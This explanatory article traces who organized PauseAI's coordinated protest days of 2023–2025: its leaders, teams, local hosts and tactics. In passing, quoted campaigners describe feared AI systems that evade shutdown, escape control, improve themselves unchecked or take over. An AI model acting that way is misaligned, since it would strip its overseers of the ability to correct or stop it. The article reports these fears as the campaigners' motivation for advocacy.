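# The organizers of PauseAI's coordinated international protest days, 2023–2025

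## PauseAI and its coordinated protest days

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group has since grown from an initiative in one country into a network. PauseAI Global, the Dutch-registered body, runs the main website and coordinates the work. National groups run their own campaigns, as does PauseAI US, a separate organization.

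Most PauseAI protests take place at a single site, often outside a company's office or a parliament. The coordinated protest days were the three occasions between October 2023 and February 2025 when people protested in many cities, each time in response to a shared public call. Each came shortly before or during an international government summit on AI, because of what PauseAI means by a pause.

### What PauseAI means by a pause

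The idea of a pause is slightly older than PauseAI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, for at least six months. Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean in practice. The institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could cover every run above some threshold.

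PauseAI kept GPT-4 as the threshold for a pause but dropped the six-month duration. In a 2024 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it safely?*, Meindertsma told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that the pause should last as long as it takes to make AI safe. It would stop only the training of the largest new models, and models already in use would stay legal.

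Meindertsma gave more detail in a 2023 article with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about extinction risks. They proposed that governments prohibit the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Regulators would estimate a model's capabilities from the computation needed to train it, and would adjust the limit over time because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. Developers could train a more capable model only once regulators were convinced that it would not escape control or set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. Researchers would first have to solve the alignment problem, or how to make an AI system act on the values people want it to have.

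The proposal's weak point is its condition for ending the pause, which Greenberg questioned in the interview. Meindertsma wanted AI to be "provably safe", meaning a mathematical guarantee that a system will not do certain dangerous things, such as evade shutdown or help someone build a biological weapon. Greenberg pointed out that a system able to find security holes in its user's code can find them in anyone's code, so a proof of safety would seem to rule out that ability. Meindertsma agreed. He said he did not know how to build a provably safe system, or exactly how to define one, and was not convinced that anyone could build one. He still argued for a pause, because governments could lift it whenever they chose, while nobody could take back a superhuman AI. That argument supports stopping while uncertain but doesn't help decide when to start again, and he conceded that this part of the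 proposal was vague.

PauseAI later changed its threshold in the PauseAI Proposal, the standing policy document to which its protest calls refer readers. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In the version of 4 February 2025, three days before the last of the coordinated protests began, PauseAI (2025) asked for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". The threshold was now relative rather than fixed, probably because several companies had trained models well beyond GPT-4 by then. In both versions, the pause would last until people knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

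PauseAI continued to insist that a pause must become international. It holds that individual countries can and should act at once, above all the United States, where most leading AI companies are. But it argues that a company or country that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Meindertsma was still making this argument in July 2025, in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*. He added that a global pause is enforceable because very few firms can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. Governments could supervise whoever buys the chips, much as they supervise buyers of uranium enrichment equipment.

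An agreement of that kind requires governments to meet and negotiate, and PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* concludes that a summit is the only way to a true pause. It cites as precedents the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the 2001 Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants. So the group first demanded an AI summit before any existed.

### Meindertsma and the Brussels protest

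Meindertsma is a database engineer. Before PauseAI he co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for involving people in political decisions, and ran Ontola.io, a Dutch software firm whose products aim to give people more control over their data. He told Clearer Thinking that for about seven years he had thought of AI safety as an interesting abstraction, a problem that would not arise in his lifetime and that other people would fix. GPT-3 and GPT-4 changed his view. Around the launch of GPT-4 he went through about two months of what he later recognized as grief, and struggled to understand why people who accepted the risk intellectually did not act on it.

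He put his job on hold to work on the campaign. In a mid-June Euronews report, *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, Khatsenkova (2023) quoted him as seeing "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine within the next couple of months, which did not happen. More concretely, he feared that AI would learn to find zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws not yet known to the software's makers, and that such a system could shut down power grids or other infrastructure. PauseAI had nearly 300 members at that point, a few weeks after its launch.

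PauseAI held what it describes as its first public action, a protest in Brussels, on 23 May 2023. In its call for the protest, PauseAI (2023) invited volunteers to the Microsoft Innovation Center on Rue Montoyer for an hour and a quarter around noon. It chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was, in its view, racing Google and Anthropic. PauseAI demanded that governments, and the European Union in particular, organize a summit on the risks of AI and pause its development.

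Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that seven people came. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to speak there, he said, and he had told a journalist beforehand that it would probably be the world's first protest against AI as an existential threat. The journalist talked with the group for half an hour, and Politico then ran an article about a "rag-tag group" trying to pause AI. Meindertsma thought the description was fair, saying they were worried people rather than professional protesters.

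Brussels may not have been PauseAI's first protest, although the founding story suggests it was. An early version of the group's list of past protests, which PauseAI kept up to February 2024, has two earlier entries, one at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. Brussels may have been the first protest that Meindertsma organized himself. The group was active in three cities within its first weeks, but it issued a separate call for each target and did not try to present the protests as one event.

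### The AI summits

Within weeks of the Brussels protest, which seven people held outside a Microsoft building, the British government announced that it would host a summit on AI safety. PauseAI likes to mention the timing, but nothing in its account connects the protest to the decision.

*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the three summits that followed. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 and was limited to 100 participants. It produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged risks from AI, including problems of control.

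South Korea hosted the second AI safety summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was smaller than the first and partly virtual. Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments there.

The third summit was held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and its official themes focused more on investment, adoption and inclusion than on safety. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final declaration.

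None of the three summits produced a binding treaty, let alone a pause, but they were the closest thing to the negotiations PauseAI had asked for. They also helped PauseAI by giving reporters a new reason to write about AI risk. Meindertsma told Greenberg that he sees protest as a way to get journalists and social media to bring the subject to people who would otherwise not discuss it. He had also noticed that the press covered the first protests well but hardly covered some later ones, once the story was no longer new.

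### The three coordinated protest days

PauseAI's first coordinated protest day was Saturday 21 October 2023, eleven days before the Bletchley Park AI summit. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) announced simultaneous protests in eight countries and said it expected the largest protest for an AI moratorium so far "by a wide margin". The evidence that the day went ahead is thin but sufficient. *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023), a London local newspaper report published the day before, described the plan to meet in Parliament Square. Afterwards the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another advocacy group, wrote in its newsletter that the international protests had taken place and pointed readers to recordings of the speeches.

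The second protest day was Monday, 13 May 2024, eight days before the Seoul summit. An early draft of PauseAI's call (2024) mistakenly gave the day as a Saturday and named only San Francisco and Berlin, but Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported for *Time* that protests took place in thirteen countries. This is the best documented of the three days because a reporter from an international magazine attended the London protest and wrote about it that evening. Some ministers were not planning to go to Seoul, and one aim of the protests was to persuade them to attend and to open treaty negotiations. In London, the protesters stood outside the government department responsible for technology.

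The third protest was spread over five days, from 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit, to 11 February, the summit's last day. In *Next International Protest*, PauseAI listed cities in Europe, North America, Africa and Australia, some with details still to come, and invited anyone who wanted to add a city to contact its protest team, the volunteers who support local organizers. London's protest was on Sunday, 9 February, according to Valentine Jones's report in a local paper, *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. Under this looser format, an event on any of the five days counts as part of the February protest.

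### The November 2024 protest

PauseAI also lists an "International PauseAI Protest November 2024" in an index of its web pages, alongside the calls for October 2023 and May 2024, which complicates the count of protest days.

France had planned its summit for November 2024 but postponed it to February. In September, the American and British governments announced two meetings in San Francisco. One was the first gathering of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced AI, set for 20 and 21 November (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*). The other was a British-run conference on safety frameworks on 21 and 22 November. A post on PauseAI's Discord server, *2024 November SF AI Safety Summit* (2024), welcomed the news and proposed a protest there, while noting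 that it was "a bit short-notice".

Whether that San Francisco protest happened is not documented. The only local event on record was at the University of Victoria in Canada. Its event page, *PauseAI Protest at UVic* (Trim, 2024), uses the heading of the international protest, links to PauseAI's call and gives the reasons for protesting. The page gives no date but mentions the gathering on 20 and 21 November, so the protest most likely fell on or near those days. The plan was modest. The host expected to be there between classes and told anyone who found the spot empty to hold up a sign and start talking to people.

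The November 2024 call to protest was international, but only one participating city is known, and the evidence there is an invitation, with no report that anyone came. PauseAI's own milestones list nothing between May 2024 and February 2025. Unless evidence of a second city turns up, November 2024 does not qualify as a coordinated protest day.

### Single-site protests

PauseAI usually protested in one place. Its list of protests up to February 2024 has fifteen entries, two of them marked as not officially PauseAI's, and only the one on 21 October 2023 is listed as international. The group had also announced protests for 18 July 2023 at the Foreign Office in London and the United Nations in New York, but cancelled the New York protest.

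The protest at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the summit, is the single-site protest most easily mistaken for a coordinated day. In its call for the protest, PauseAI (2023) repeated the October call's requests to policymakers, companies and summit guests word for word and included the same statement from Meindertsma. The milestones on PauseAI's website include Bletchley but leave out 21 October, so someone who relied on that page alone would conclude that the group's first multi-city protest came in May 2024.

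Two other well-known protests targeted companies and were not tied to a summit. On 12 February 2024, people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters at an event PauseAI billed jointly with a group called No AGI. In June 2025, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over safety commitments it accused the company of breaking. Participants staged a mock trial on the doorstep, and Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, spoke to a man who had flown in from Philadelphia. PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet and held its first training conference, PauseCon, the same month.

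Drawing people to one city has since produced larger gatherings than the coordinated model, in which each city turns out its own small crowd. PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, organized a London march in 2026 that drew an estimated 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*.

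## Who coordinated the protest days centrally

A small group of volunteers, most working in their free time, ran the protest days for PauseAI as a whole. They chose the date, wrote the public call, looked for people to host protests in their own cities, and gave them flyers to print and text to post. Joep Meindertsma was the group's director and usual spokesman on all three occasions. The people who worked under him are harder to identify because PauseAI assigned most of the work to teams whose leaders changed.

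### How PauseAI planned a protest day

PauseAI's Protest team was responsible for setting the date. According to PauseAI's team page, it also planned protests, responded to events, settled on a clear message, and trained and equipped local organizers. Summit dates limited the choice of protest dates, but it is unclear who picked each one. The host of *2 PauseAI Copenhagen protest* (2025) posted an invitation on 17 January, so the February 2025 dates were public at least three weeks ahead.

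PauseAI Global then published a single call for all cities on its website, with the reasons for protesting, the demands and a list of locations. According to PauseAI's description of its own structure, PauseAI Global also manages the social media accounts. The call also circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, posted there on the eve of the October 2023 protests, listed seven locations in six countries, while PauseAI's press release had announced protests in eight countries. Either two countries had dropped out, or nobody was keeping the lists consistent. For the Paris summit, a petition titled *Make AI safety the focus at the Paris AI Action Summit* also invited signers to join the protests.

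PauseAI recruited cities mainly through its server on Discord, a group chat platform, which more than 1,500 people had joined by the time of one 2024 version of the team page. The October 2023 protest list ended with an invitation for readers to propose their own country there, and the Protest team took offers on the same server in 2025. Because the planners took the cities that volunteers offered, the protests were spread unevenly across countries. The February 2025 list included three protests in Norway and one each in Germany and France. Other groups hosted some of the protests, such as Align the World, which organized the one in Ottawa in October 2023.

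A host who signed up could then draw on shared materials. PauseAI offers a flyer template, its brand orange and a set of typefaces, so that posters made in different countries look alike. It also gives microgrants for volunteers' projects and events. Its guide for hosts, *Organizing a protest*, recommends stickers, posters and chalk stencils with a QR code linking to the event's page. The guide adds that listings on other sites may already exist for a protest that is part of an international one, so the central organizers evidently posted some of them.

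They also seem to have supplied the wording for local hosts' pages. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* and PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)* share whole paragraphs, including a promise of "17 other PauseAI protests in cities around the world". With the host city, that makes 18, the same number of cities as on PauseAI's call. The hosts probably copied a common template, so their pages are evidence that PauseAI planned 18 protests, but not independent evidence that 18 took place.

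Finally, PauseAI issued its own press release for the October 2023 protests. According to the guide, hosts should also send a release to local journalists 24 to 48 hours beforehand, inviting them to attend and interview the protesters.

### Meindertsma as director and spokesman

Meindertsma was the public voice of the central organization. The October 2023 call included a statement from him, he gave the long interviews explaining PauseAI's aims, and PauseAI gave his personal address as its general contact.

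His internal jobs were less visible. Different versions of the 2024 team page list him as leader of the teams for social media, funding and microgrants, and the Dutch board. Two of these mattered directly to the protest days, since social media spread the call to protest and microgrants could pay a host's expenses. No version lists him as leader of the Protest team. He probably did more of the practical work in 2023, when the organization was younger and less formal. PauseAI became a registered foundation only in February 2024, four months after the first coordinated protest day, and some time later it was still telling donors that it couldn't afford full-time staff.

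### The Protest team and its leaders

Four versions of the team page survive from 2024, and they differ on who was in charge of protests. None has a date, so their order is unknown.

One version of PauseAI's list of teams has six teams, none of them for protests. The closest is a Mass Mobilization team under Guido Reichstadter, which helped people form local groups. In two other versions, William Baird leads a Protest team; the press lead is Hugo Guzman in one and Felix De Simone in the other. In the remaining version, Holly Elmore leads the Protest team. Baird or Elmore may have led it during the May 2024 protests, or it may not have existed yet.

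Besides handling dates and messages, Baird's team had to make sure that the social media and press volunteers helped with protests when needed. Baird therefore depended on people who answered to other team leaders, and his role was more to coordinate volunteers than to command them.

Elmore came to PauseAI through organizing protests. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and worked at a think tank before she took up campaigning. When The Inside View interviewed her for *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, in the months around the Bletchley summit, she was running the American side of the movement and had organized two protests, one against Meta's policy of releasing its language models openly and one just before the summit. The Meta protest is probably the San Francisco event of 29 September 2023 that PauseAI lists as not officially its own.

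She went on to lead PauseAI US, and *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes her as its founder and executive director. So for at least part of 2024, PauseAI had entrusted its international protests to someone whose main role was in the American movement, and the two organizations overlapped in people and work.

De Simone leads the Organisers team in all three versions that include one. The team tracked local organizing and shared good practices between cities. He also led the Lobby team and the Oversight team, which managed the other teams. In two of the three versions, he was also responsible for press releases. His central role in 2024 is the best documented after Meindertsma's, although his work with local organizers went on all year and only partly concerned the coordinated days.

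The teams' duties sometimes overlapped. In the version with Guzman, Reichstadter's team leads meetings where local organizers share ideas, while De Simone's team shares best practices among them. A volunteer planning a protest might reasonably have gone to either of them, or to Baird.

### February 2025 and the first paid organizer

The leader of the Protest team for the February 2025 protests has not been identified. PauseAI's call directed prospective hosts to the team as a whole, and the event pages for Copenhagen, New York and Stockholm don't name its leader. Naming Baird or Elmore based on their 2024 roles would be a guess.

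By then, however, PauseAI probably had a paid organizer. According to its funding plan, PauseAI had about €90,000 in the bank and intended to hire an organizing director first, even if it raised nothing more. The director would build the community, organize events and make volunteers more effective. PauseAI would hire a campaign director, specifically for large campaigns and protests, only once it had raised €600,000.

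Ella Hughes, who had a trade union background, became PauseAI's Organizing Director. PauseAI's November 2025 newsletter, *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, announced that she would leave at the end of the year after a year as the group's first full-time employee. She would therefore have started around the end of 2024, in time for the Paris protests in February. PauseAI credited her with making many aspects of the organization more professional. Supporting the hosts of the February protests would have fitted her job, but there is no direct evidence of what she did for them or that she led the Protest team.

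The dates also mean that PauseAI held the October 2023 and May 2024 protests without any full-time employee of its own.

### The dispute over tactics in May 2024

The protesters of May 2024 were still working out how to protest. At the London event, about 20 people tried a chant for safe AI, hesitated over when they wanted it, and switched to one demanding a pause now, according to a Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*

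They also disagreed about how disruptive the protests should be. According to Wired, some members raised the idea of sit-ins, in which protesters occupy a place and refuse to leave. Meindertsma and Elmore kept to lawful, moderate protest.

If a protest is meant to win press coverage, as Meindertsma held, the members who wanted sit-ins had a point, since disruption makes news. PauseAI saw a similar effect in September 2025, when Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and two other men held one outside Google DeepMind in London. PauseAI told its supporters that it had not organized the strikes, but that they had already drawn significant media attention. It expressed great respect for the strikers and admitted that it was hard to know which tactics work best. This support was consistent with its May 2024 position, since a hunger strike breaks no law, but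 the group still had no settled view on tactics.

Da Rui and Fournes defended moderation more fully in 2026, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They begin with a politician who privately agrees about the danger but does nothing because no voters are asking her to act. In their view, a protest shows her that such voters exist and are serious. They borrow from Bill Moyer, an American social movement strategist, the idea that a movement needs ordinary citizens who understand the problem, change agents who organize them, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force an issue onto the agenda from the margins. PauseAI wants to be the change agent. If it looked like a group of rebels, it would lose credibility with the mainstream voters it hopes to organize and make it harder for them to voice their concern.

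The argument gives a good reason to avoid sit-ins, but the coordinated days struggled to meet the standard it sets. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Protests in thirteen countries on one day show unity and some commitment, but a London crowd of about 20, which Gordon also counted, doesn't show numbers. A small group that rules out disruption needs either more people or another way to get noticed, and PauseAI has since concentrated on finding more people.

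### The later leadership

PauseAI's central organization changed in September 2025, when it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute and advertised four paid positions. The institute is the nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By then PauseAI had more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries.

PauseAI had a new chief executive within months. Its article *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* introduced a former machine learning engineer who had taken a sabbatical after growing worried about the pace of AI. Fournes joined PauseAI in November 2023, just after its first coordinated protest day, and rose through its volunteer structure. He led the team that welcomed new members in 2024 and later directed PauseAI's French group, whose protests featured in about 30 articles in the French press. Clémence Peyrot succeeded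 him in France.

PauseAI advertised Hughes's job on its website, and Irina Tavera now holds it. According to PauseAI's 2026 description of its structure, she is responsible for supporting the chapters, running campaigns and managing the national directors. She is now paid to do much of what the volunteer Protest and Organisers teams did in 2024. Fournes is in charge of strategy, budget and outside relationships, while a communications director, Jonathan Moody, handles messaging and the media.

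Meindertsma no longer runs PauseAI, which lists him as founder and chair of the board. Otto Barten, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a pause with him, is also on the board.

### The break with PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US shared a name and a cause, so outsiders could easily take them for one organization. PauseAI itself blurred the distinction on its *About Us* page, which lists PauseAI US among its network's national organizations and Elmore among the leaders of national chapters. By 2026 PauseAI's leaders wanted more distance. Da Rui and Fournes opened their post with a note that it was not about PauseAI US, "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach".

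Later that year PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, citing attacks on people's character. PauseAI said it supported pointing out harmful actions but condemned such attacks as contrary to its commitment to nonviolence, both in principle and in their results. It argued that a movement could not win by vilifying people it needed to negotiate with, or become broad and lasting if it relied on shaming and personal drama. It also said it looked forward to working with supporters in the United States.

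Elmore had already defended publicly criticizing individuals, which she calls callouts, in a series of posts in June 2026. In *On callouts*, she argues that holding back from correcting the people who build dangerous AI sacrifices the whole world for their comfort. Her second post adds that everyone she has called out had already consciously chosen to side with an AI company, so in her view being gentle with them protects people who knew what they were doing.

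The two positions rest partly on different guesses about who can still be persuaded. PauseAI expects to need some of the people it criticizes, so it sees every insult as a risk of losing an ally. If Elmore is right that her targets have made up their minds, calling them out loses few potential allies and may deter others from making the same choice. Neither side has offered much more than its own judgment about how callouts affect everyone else who reads them, including the ordinary supporters both organizations are trying to recruit.

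## Who organized the protests in each city

The central teams could choose a date and write a call for protests, but a city only had one if somebody there offered to host it. Some hosts signed an event page or talked to a reporter, but many left no record of their names.

### What a local organizer does

PauseAI tells prospective hosts that even a protest with one participant can have a big impact, especially if it gets media attention, and that the most important thing is to just do it. Its protest guide then covers the tasks in roughly the order a host would do them.

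The host first chooses a site. PauseAI recommends an easily reached place that matches the message, such as a company's headquarters, a parliament or a ministry. The host also needs a clear demand, preferably addressed to a particular government or politician. On coordinated protest days, the central call already included the date and the demands, so the host mainly had to choose the site.

Next the host opens a sign-up page, usually on Luma, an event-listing service. PauseAI also accepts Facebook or a WhatsApp group, as long as the host can tell people about changes. The protest should also have a page on PauseAI's website, which the group's volunteers will make if the host wants help. The host advertises online about two weeks ahead and again the day before. PauseAI suggests handing out flyers near the site exactly one week before the protest, at the same hour, because people who pass by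 weekly are likely to be there again.

Signs should have large letters and few words. PauseAI reimburses printing costs. It advises against swearing on signs, since the media often won't publish it. The host sends a press release, then prepares quotes for any journalists who turn up.

Much of the advice is about pictures. The host should find someone who isn't taking part to film, keep the protesters close together, and crop the photographs to make the scene look more crowded. This is sensible publicity, but it makes the organizers' own photographs poor evidence of how many people came. The protest should start with ridiculous dances or chants to raise the energy, and end with drinks.

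PauseAI also has a code of conduct with eight commitments for protesters. Protesters promise to stay nonviolent, obey the law, treat police and bystanders with respect, and talk about solutions rather than doom. They also agree to report hazards, threatening behavior and breaches of the code to the organizers or the authorities. The code has no instructions for organizers who receive a report, so a volunteer organizing for the first time could end up deciding alone whether to send somebody home.

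In its guide for local groups, PauseAI recommends that hosts find a partner early. It also suggests dividing the work among a media coordinator, an events planner and a "coalition builder" who recruits from other organizations, although a protest might draw only a dozen people.

### The Copenhagen protest of February 2025

In the invitation to Copenhagen's protest during the Paris summit, the host promised to bring printed signs on wooden backs, in several sizes, for everyone who registered. Hot drinks would probably be delivered. The host also planned to invite a documentary maker to record the protest, and PauseAI Danmark would pay for dinner at a nearby restaurant afterwards.

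Most of this follows PauseAI's advice. The one difference is that PauseAI suggests a sign-making party before the protest, whereas the host of the outdoor protest in Copenhagen in February did the preparation for everybody. Participants only had to register and turn up.

The host of PauseAI's second protest in Copenhagen, whose name is not on record, also hosted "ACX meetups", gatherings for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. The documentary maker had already filmed one of these. The host was evidently drawing on an existing social circle, as PauseAI recommends when it says that the best volunteers are often people an organizer already knows. The first Copenhagen protest may have been in October 2023, when the city was on the list for the first coordinated day, but no host is on record for it.

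### London

London has the most continuous record, thanks to Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller, who organized PauseAI's first British protest outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in King's Cross. According to Valentine Jones, they set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. If this was the DeepMind protest on PauseAI's early list, which came just before the Brussels one, Stewart and Miller have a better claim than Meindertsma to have held the group's first protest.

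Stewart spoke publicly for the London protest of 21 October 2023. Foot, who interviewed him for the local paper, called him a founder of PauseAI in Britain but did not say who hosted the protest. Stewart may well have been one of the hosts. He told Foot that he feared cheap mass surveillance by governments and an AI takeover that could end in human extinction, and that fear and a sense of injustice motivated him more than optimism or pessimism. He said he had become slightly more hopeful about politicians because the British government seemed to take the subject more seriously than other governments did.

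Miller organized the London protest of 13 May 2024 and co-hosted the one in Parliament Square on 9 February 2025. He told Valentine Jones that governments were racing ahead without society's consent, and that he wanted Britain to lead internationally because its AI safety institute was the biggest in the world. The name of the other 2025 co-host is not on record. In her article, Jones mentions Stewart only as Miller's partner in the 2023 protest, which does not establish that he co-hosted the one in 2025.

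### San Francisco and New York

Holly Elmore almost certainly organized the San Francisco protest of October 2023, which was part of PauseAI's international protest. She described a protest before the Bletchley summit to The Inside View, and it was most likely in San Francisco because her independent protest against Meta, about three weeks earlier in September, was there too. The Campaign for AI Safety advertised the Meta protest under her name.

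Elmore also recruited for the other cities. In *TOMORROW* (Elmore, 2023), published the day before the protests, she asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to attend the nearest one. Many people on that forum help causes by donating or doing research. Elmore argued that neither could substitute for attending, because the public instinctively understands what it means when people show up in person.

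In May 2024, Liron Shapira spoke for PauseAI outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. KQED, the local public broadcaster, identified him as a spokesperson, but that doesn't establish that he organized the protest. An early draft of PauseAI's call to protest sent San Franciscans to Discord for details, so people on that server presumably knew who was hosting.

Shapira told KQED that AI companies were only a few steps from building systems smarter than humanity, which nobody would know how to control. He hoped the Seoul summit would establish that companies have no right to decide on their own to release ever more advanced AI. Some protesters carried signs urging OpenAI's employees to quit. OpenAI announced a new version of its model the same day, probably by coincidence, since the protesters had chosen the date because of the summit. KQED covered the announcement and the protest in one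 story.

By February 2025, San Francisco was no longer on the list, and New York was the only American city on it. PauseAI NYC hosted events there on three consecutive days, from Sunday 9 to Tuesday 11 February. It chose the Puck Building in Manhattan for the Sunday event, and its page for the Tuesday event, *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (TUESDAY)*, has the same address. Several volunteers probably shared the work, since three days in a row would be hard for one person. They signed the event pages only as a group, and no individual's name is on record.

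### Ottawa and the allied groups

PauseAI named only one local organizer on its public list for the October 2023 protest day. This was Align the World, a separate group that ran the Ottawa protest.

The Ottawa event also provides some of the best evidence that the October protests took place. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), an investigation for the Canadian news site The Logic, includes a press photograph taken on Parliament Hill that day. It shows Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, speaking to a small group of organizers and attendees. No known record identifies him or his organization as a host. The individuals who organized Align the World's event remain unnamed.

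The Campaign for AI Safety, another ally, promoted the October protests in its newsletter, which listed Brussels and an unspecified place in Italy among the locations. Neither location appears in Elmore's post or PauseAI's press release. Perhaps volunteers there had offered to host and later withdrew.

PauseAI also encourages local groups to approach climate campaigners and labor organizations, since both may have their own reasons to worry about AI. There is no sign that either kind of group hosted any of the coordinated protests. The known allies came from AI safety advocacy and, in Copenhagen, a blog's readership, so the people they brought in had probably already heard PauseAI's argument.

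### Victoria

The hosts in Victoria, Canada, departed furthest from the usual format in February 2025. According to *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)*, they planned an afternoon information session with pizza and sign-making supplies, followed by a group photograph in support of the protests elsewhere. They also planned a silent candlelit vigil at twilight, with a bell rung at intervals for anyone who wanted a signal to stop.

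The vigil's hosts welcomed anyone who felt the future was under threat, whether from AI, climate change, war, capitalism, communism or asteroids, as long as they did not criticize other people's fears. This approach fits poorly with PauseAI's code of conduct, which asks protesters to favor action over doom, but it might have attracted people who would never go to a protest about AI.

The Victoria hosts wrote as "we" and gave no names. Trim had invited people to a protest at the University of Victoria the previous November, but this invitation doesn't show who organized the February events.

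### Paris, Berlin and the Nordic cities

No available source identifies who organized the street protest in Paris. This is the most surprising gap, since the February 2025 summit took place there. PauseAI's French group, Pause IA, is the most likely organizer.

Pause IA's *Presentation Document* describes a day-long conference planned for that weekend, on 8 or 9 February, with roundtables, exhibition stands and a competition for young researchers. The group hoped for more than 200 participants and at least ten partner organizations, but had not yet confirmed an auditorium. The document lists Maxime Fournes, now PauseAI's chief executive, and Gilles Bréda as contacts. Fournes's public role in the French group before the summit makes his involvement in the protest plausible, but it doesn't show that he organized it. Whether the conference took place is also undocumented.

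PauseAI planned protests in Berlin for all three coordinated days, but only the last has a named host. Henrik Jacobsen hosted that protest, in February 2025, according to the event page, *AI-Safety Protest Berlin*. Jacobsen's page reused much of the wording of PauseAI's central call, including the list of topics on the summit's agenda.

No host is recorded for Oslo, Kristiansand or Trondheim, the three Norwegian cities on the February list. The only Norwegian name connected with the campaign is Jan-Erik Vinje, who posted PauseAI Global's petition to the summit's organizers. Vinje signed an update to the petition's supporters, *Thanks for supporting our petition that AI-safety should be the focus* (2025), as "PauseAI Team". Vinje's role was in the petition, and the location on the page is not one of the three protest cities.

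PauseAI invited people to protests in Brussels, Prague and central Stockholm, but no named host is on record for any of them. The Zürich and Milan protests are less certain, since PauseAI listed both with details to be announced.

### Melbourne

The Melbourne protest took place on Saturday 8 February 2025, on the lawn outside the State Library. PauseAI Australia's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia (by PauseAI)* presents it as the national group's event. The only organizer known by name is Mark Brown, whom Swan (2025) quoted as a co-organizer in *'Most Dangerous Technology Ever'*, a report for the Melbourne newspaper The Age. Brown said the protest aimed, at minimum, to amplify discussion of AI safety. He argued that a species facing a smarter system without a plan is going to have a problem.

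Melbourne was also on the October 2023 list, with only a sign-up link. By 2025, PauseAI's own groups were much more visible at local events. PauseAI Australia presented the Melbourne event, PauseAI NYC hosted the one in New York, and PauseAI Danmark paid for the dinner in Copenhagen.

### Central Africa

The February 2025 list included three African capitals, Brazzaville, Kinshasa and N'Djaména. Only Brazzaville, in the Republic of the Congo, has a named host, Adeline Mianguila. She signed the event page, *Manifestation Sur L'intelligence Artificielle À Brazzaville Par Rapport Avec Le Sommet D'action*, and chose the Alphonse Massamba-Debat Stadium as the site.

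Mianguila also adapted the message more than most hosts did. The page included demands for an immediate suspension of AI development and strict regulation of AI's use within the Republic of the Congo, along with an argument that the country must play a key role in protecting its citizens. Protesters in Brazzaville have little hope of influencing an American AI company directly, but they can more plausibly ask their own government to act.

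No host is on record for Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, or for N'Djaména, in Chad. PauseAI later wrote that the February protests had added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but its published list had no Kenyan city, and no Kenyan host is on record. A Kenyan host may have joined late, or PauseAI may have been mistaken.

### Hosts by city

| City | Date | Host | Source |
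|---|---|---|---|
| London | 21 October 2023 | No name on record; Alistair Stewart spoke for the protest | Foot |
| San Francisco | 21 October 2023 | Holly Elmore, almost certainly | Her interview with The Inside View |
| Ottawa | 21 October 2023 | Align the World | PauseAI |
| Boston, The Hague, Copenhagen, Melbourne, Berlin, Jerusalem | 21 October 2023 | No name on record | PauseAI |
| London | 13 May 2024 | Joseph Miller | Gordon, for the date and place |
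| San Francisco | 13 May 2024 | No name on record; Liron Shapira was a spokesman | KQED |
| Berlin | 13 May 2024 | No name on record | PauseAI |
| London | 9 February 2025 | Joseph Miller, co-host | Valentine Jones |
| New York | 9–11 February 2025 | PauseAI NYC | PauseAI NYC |
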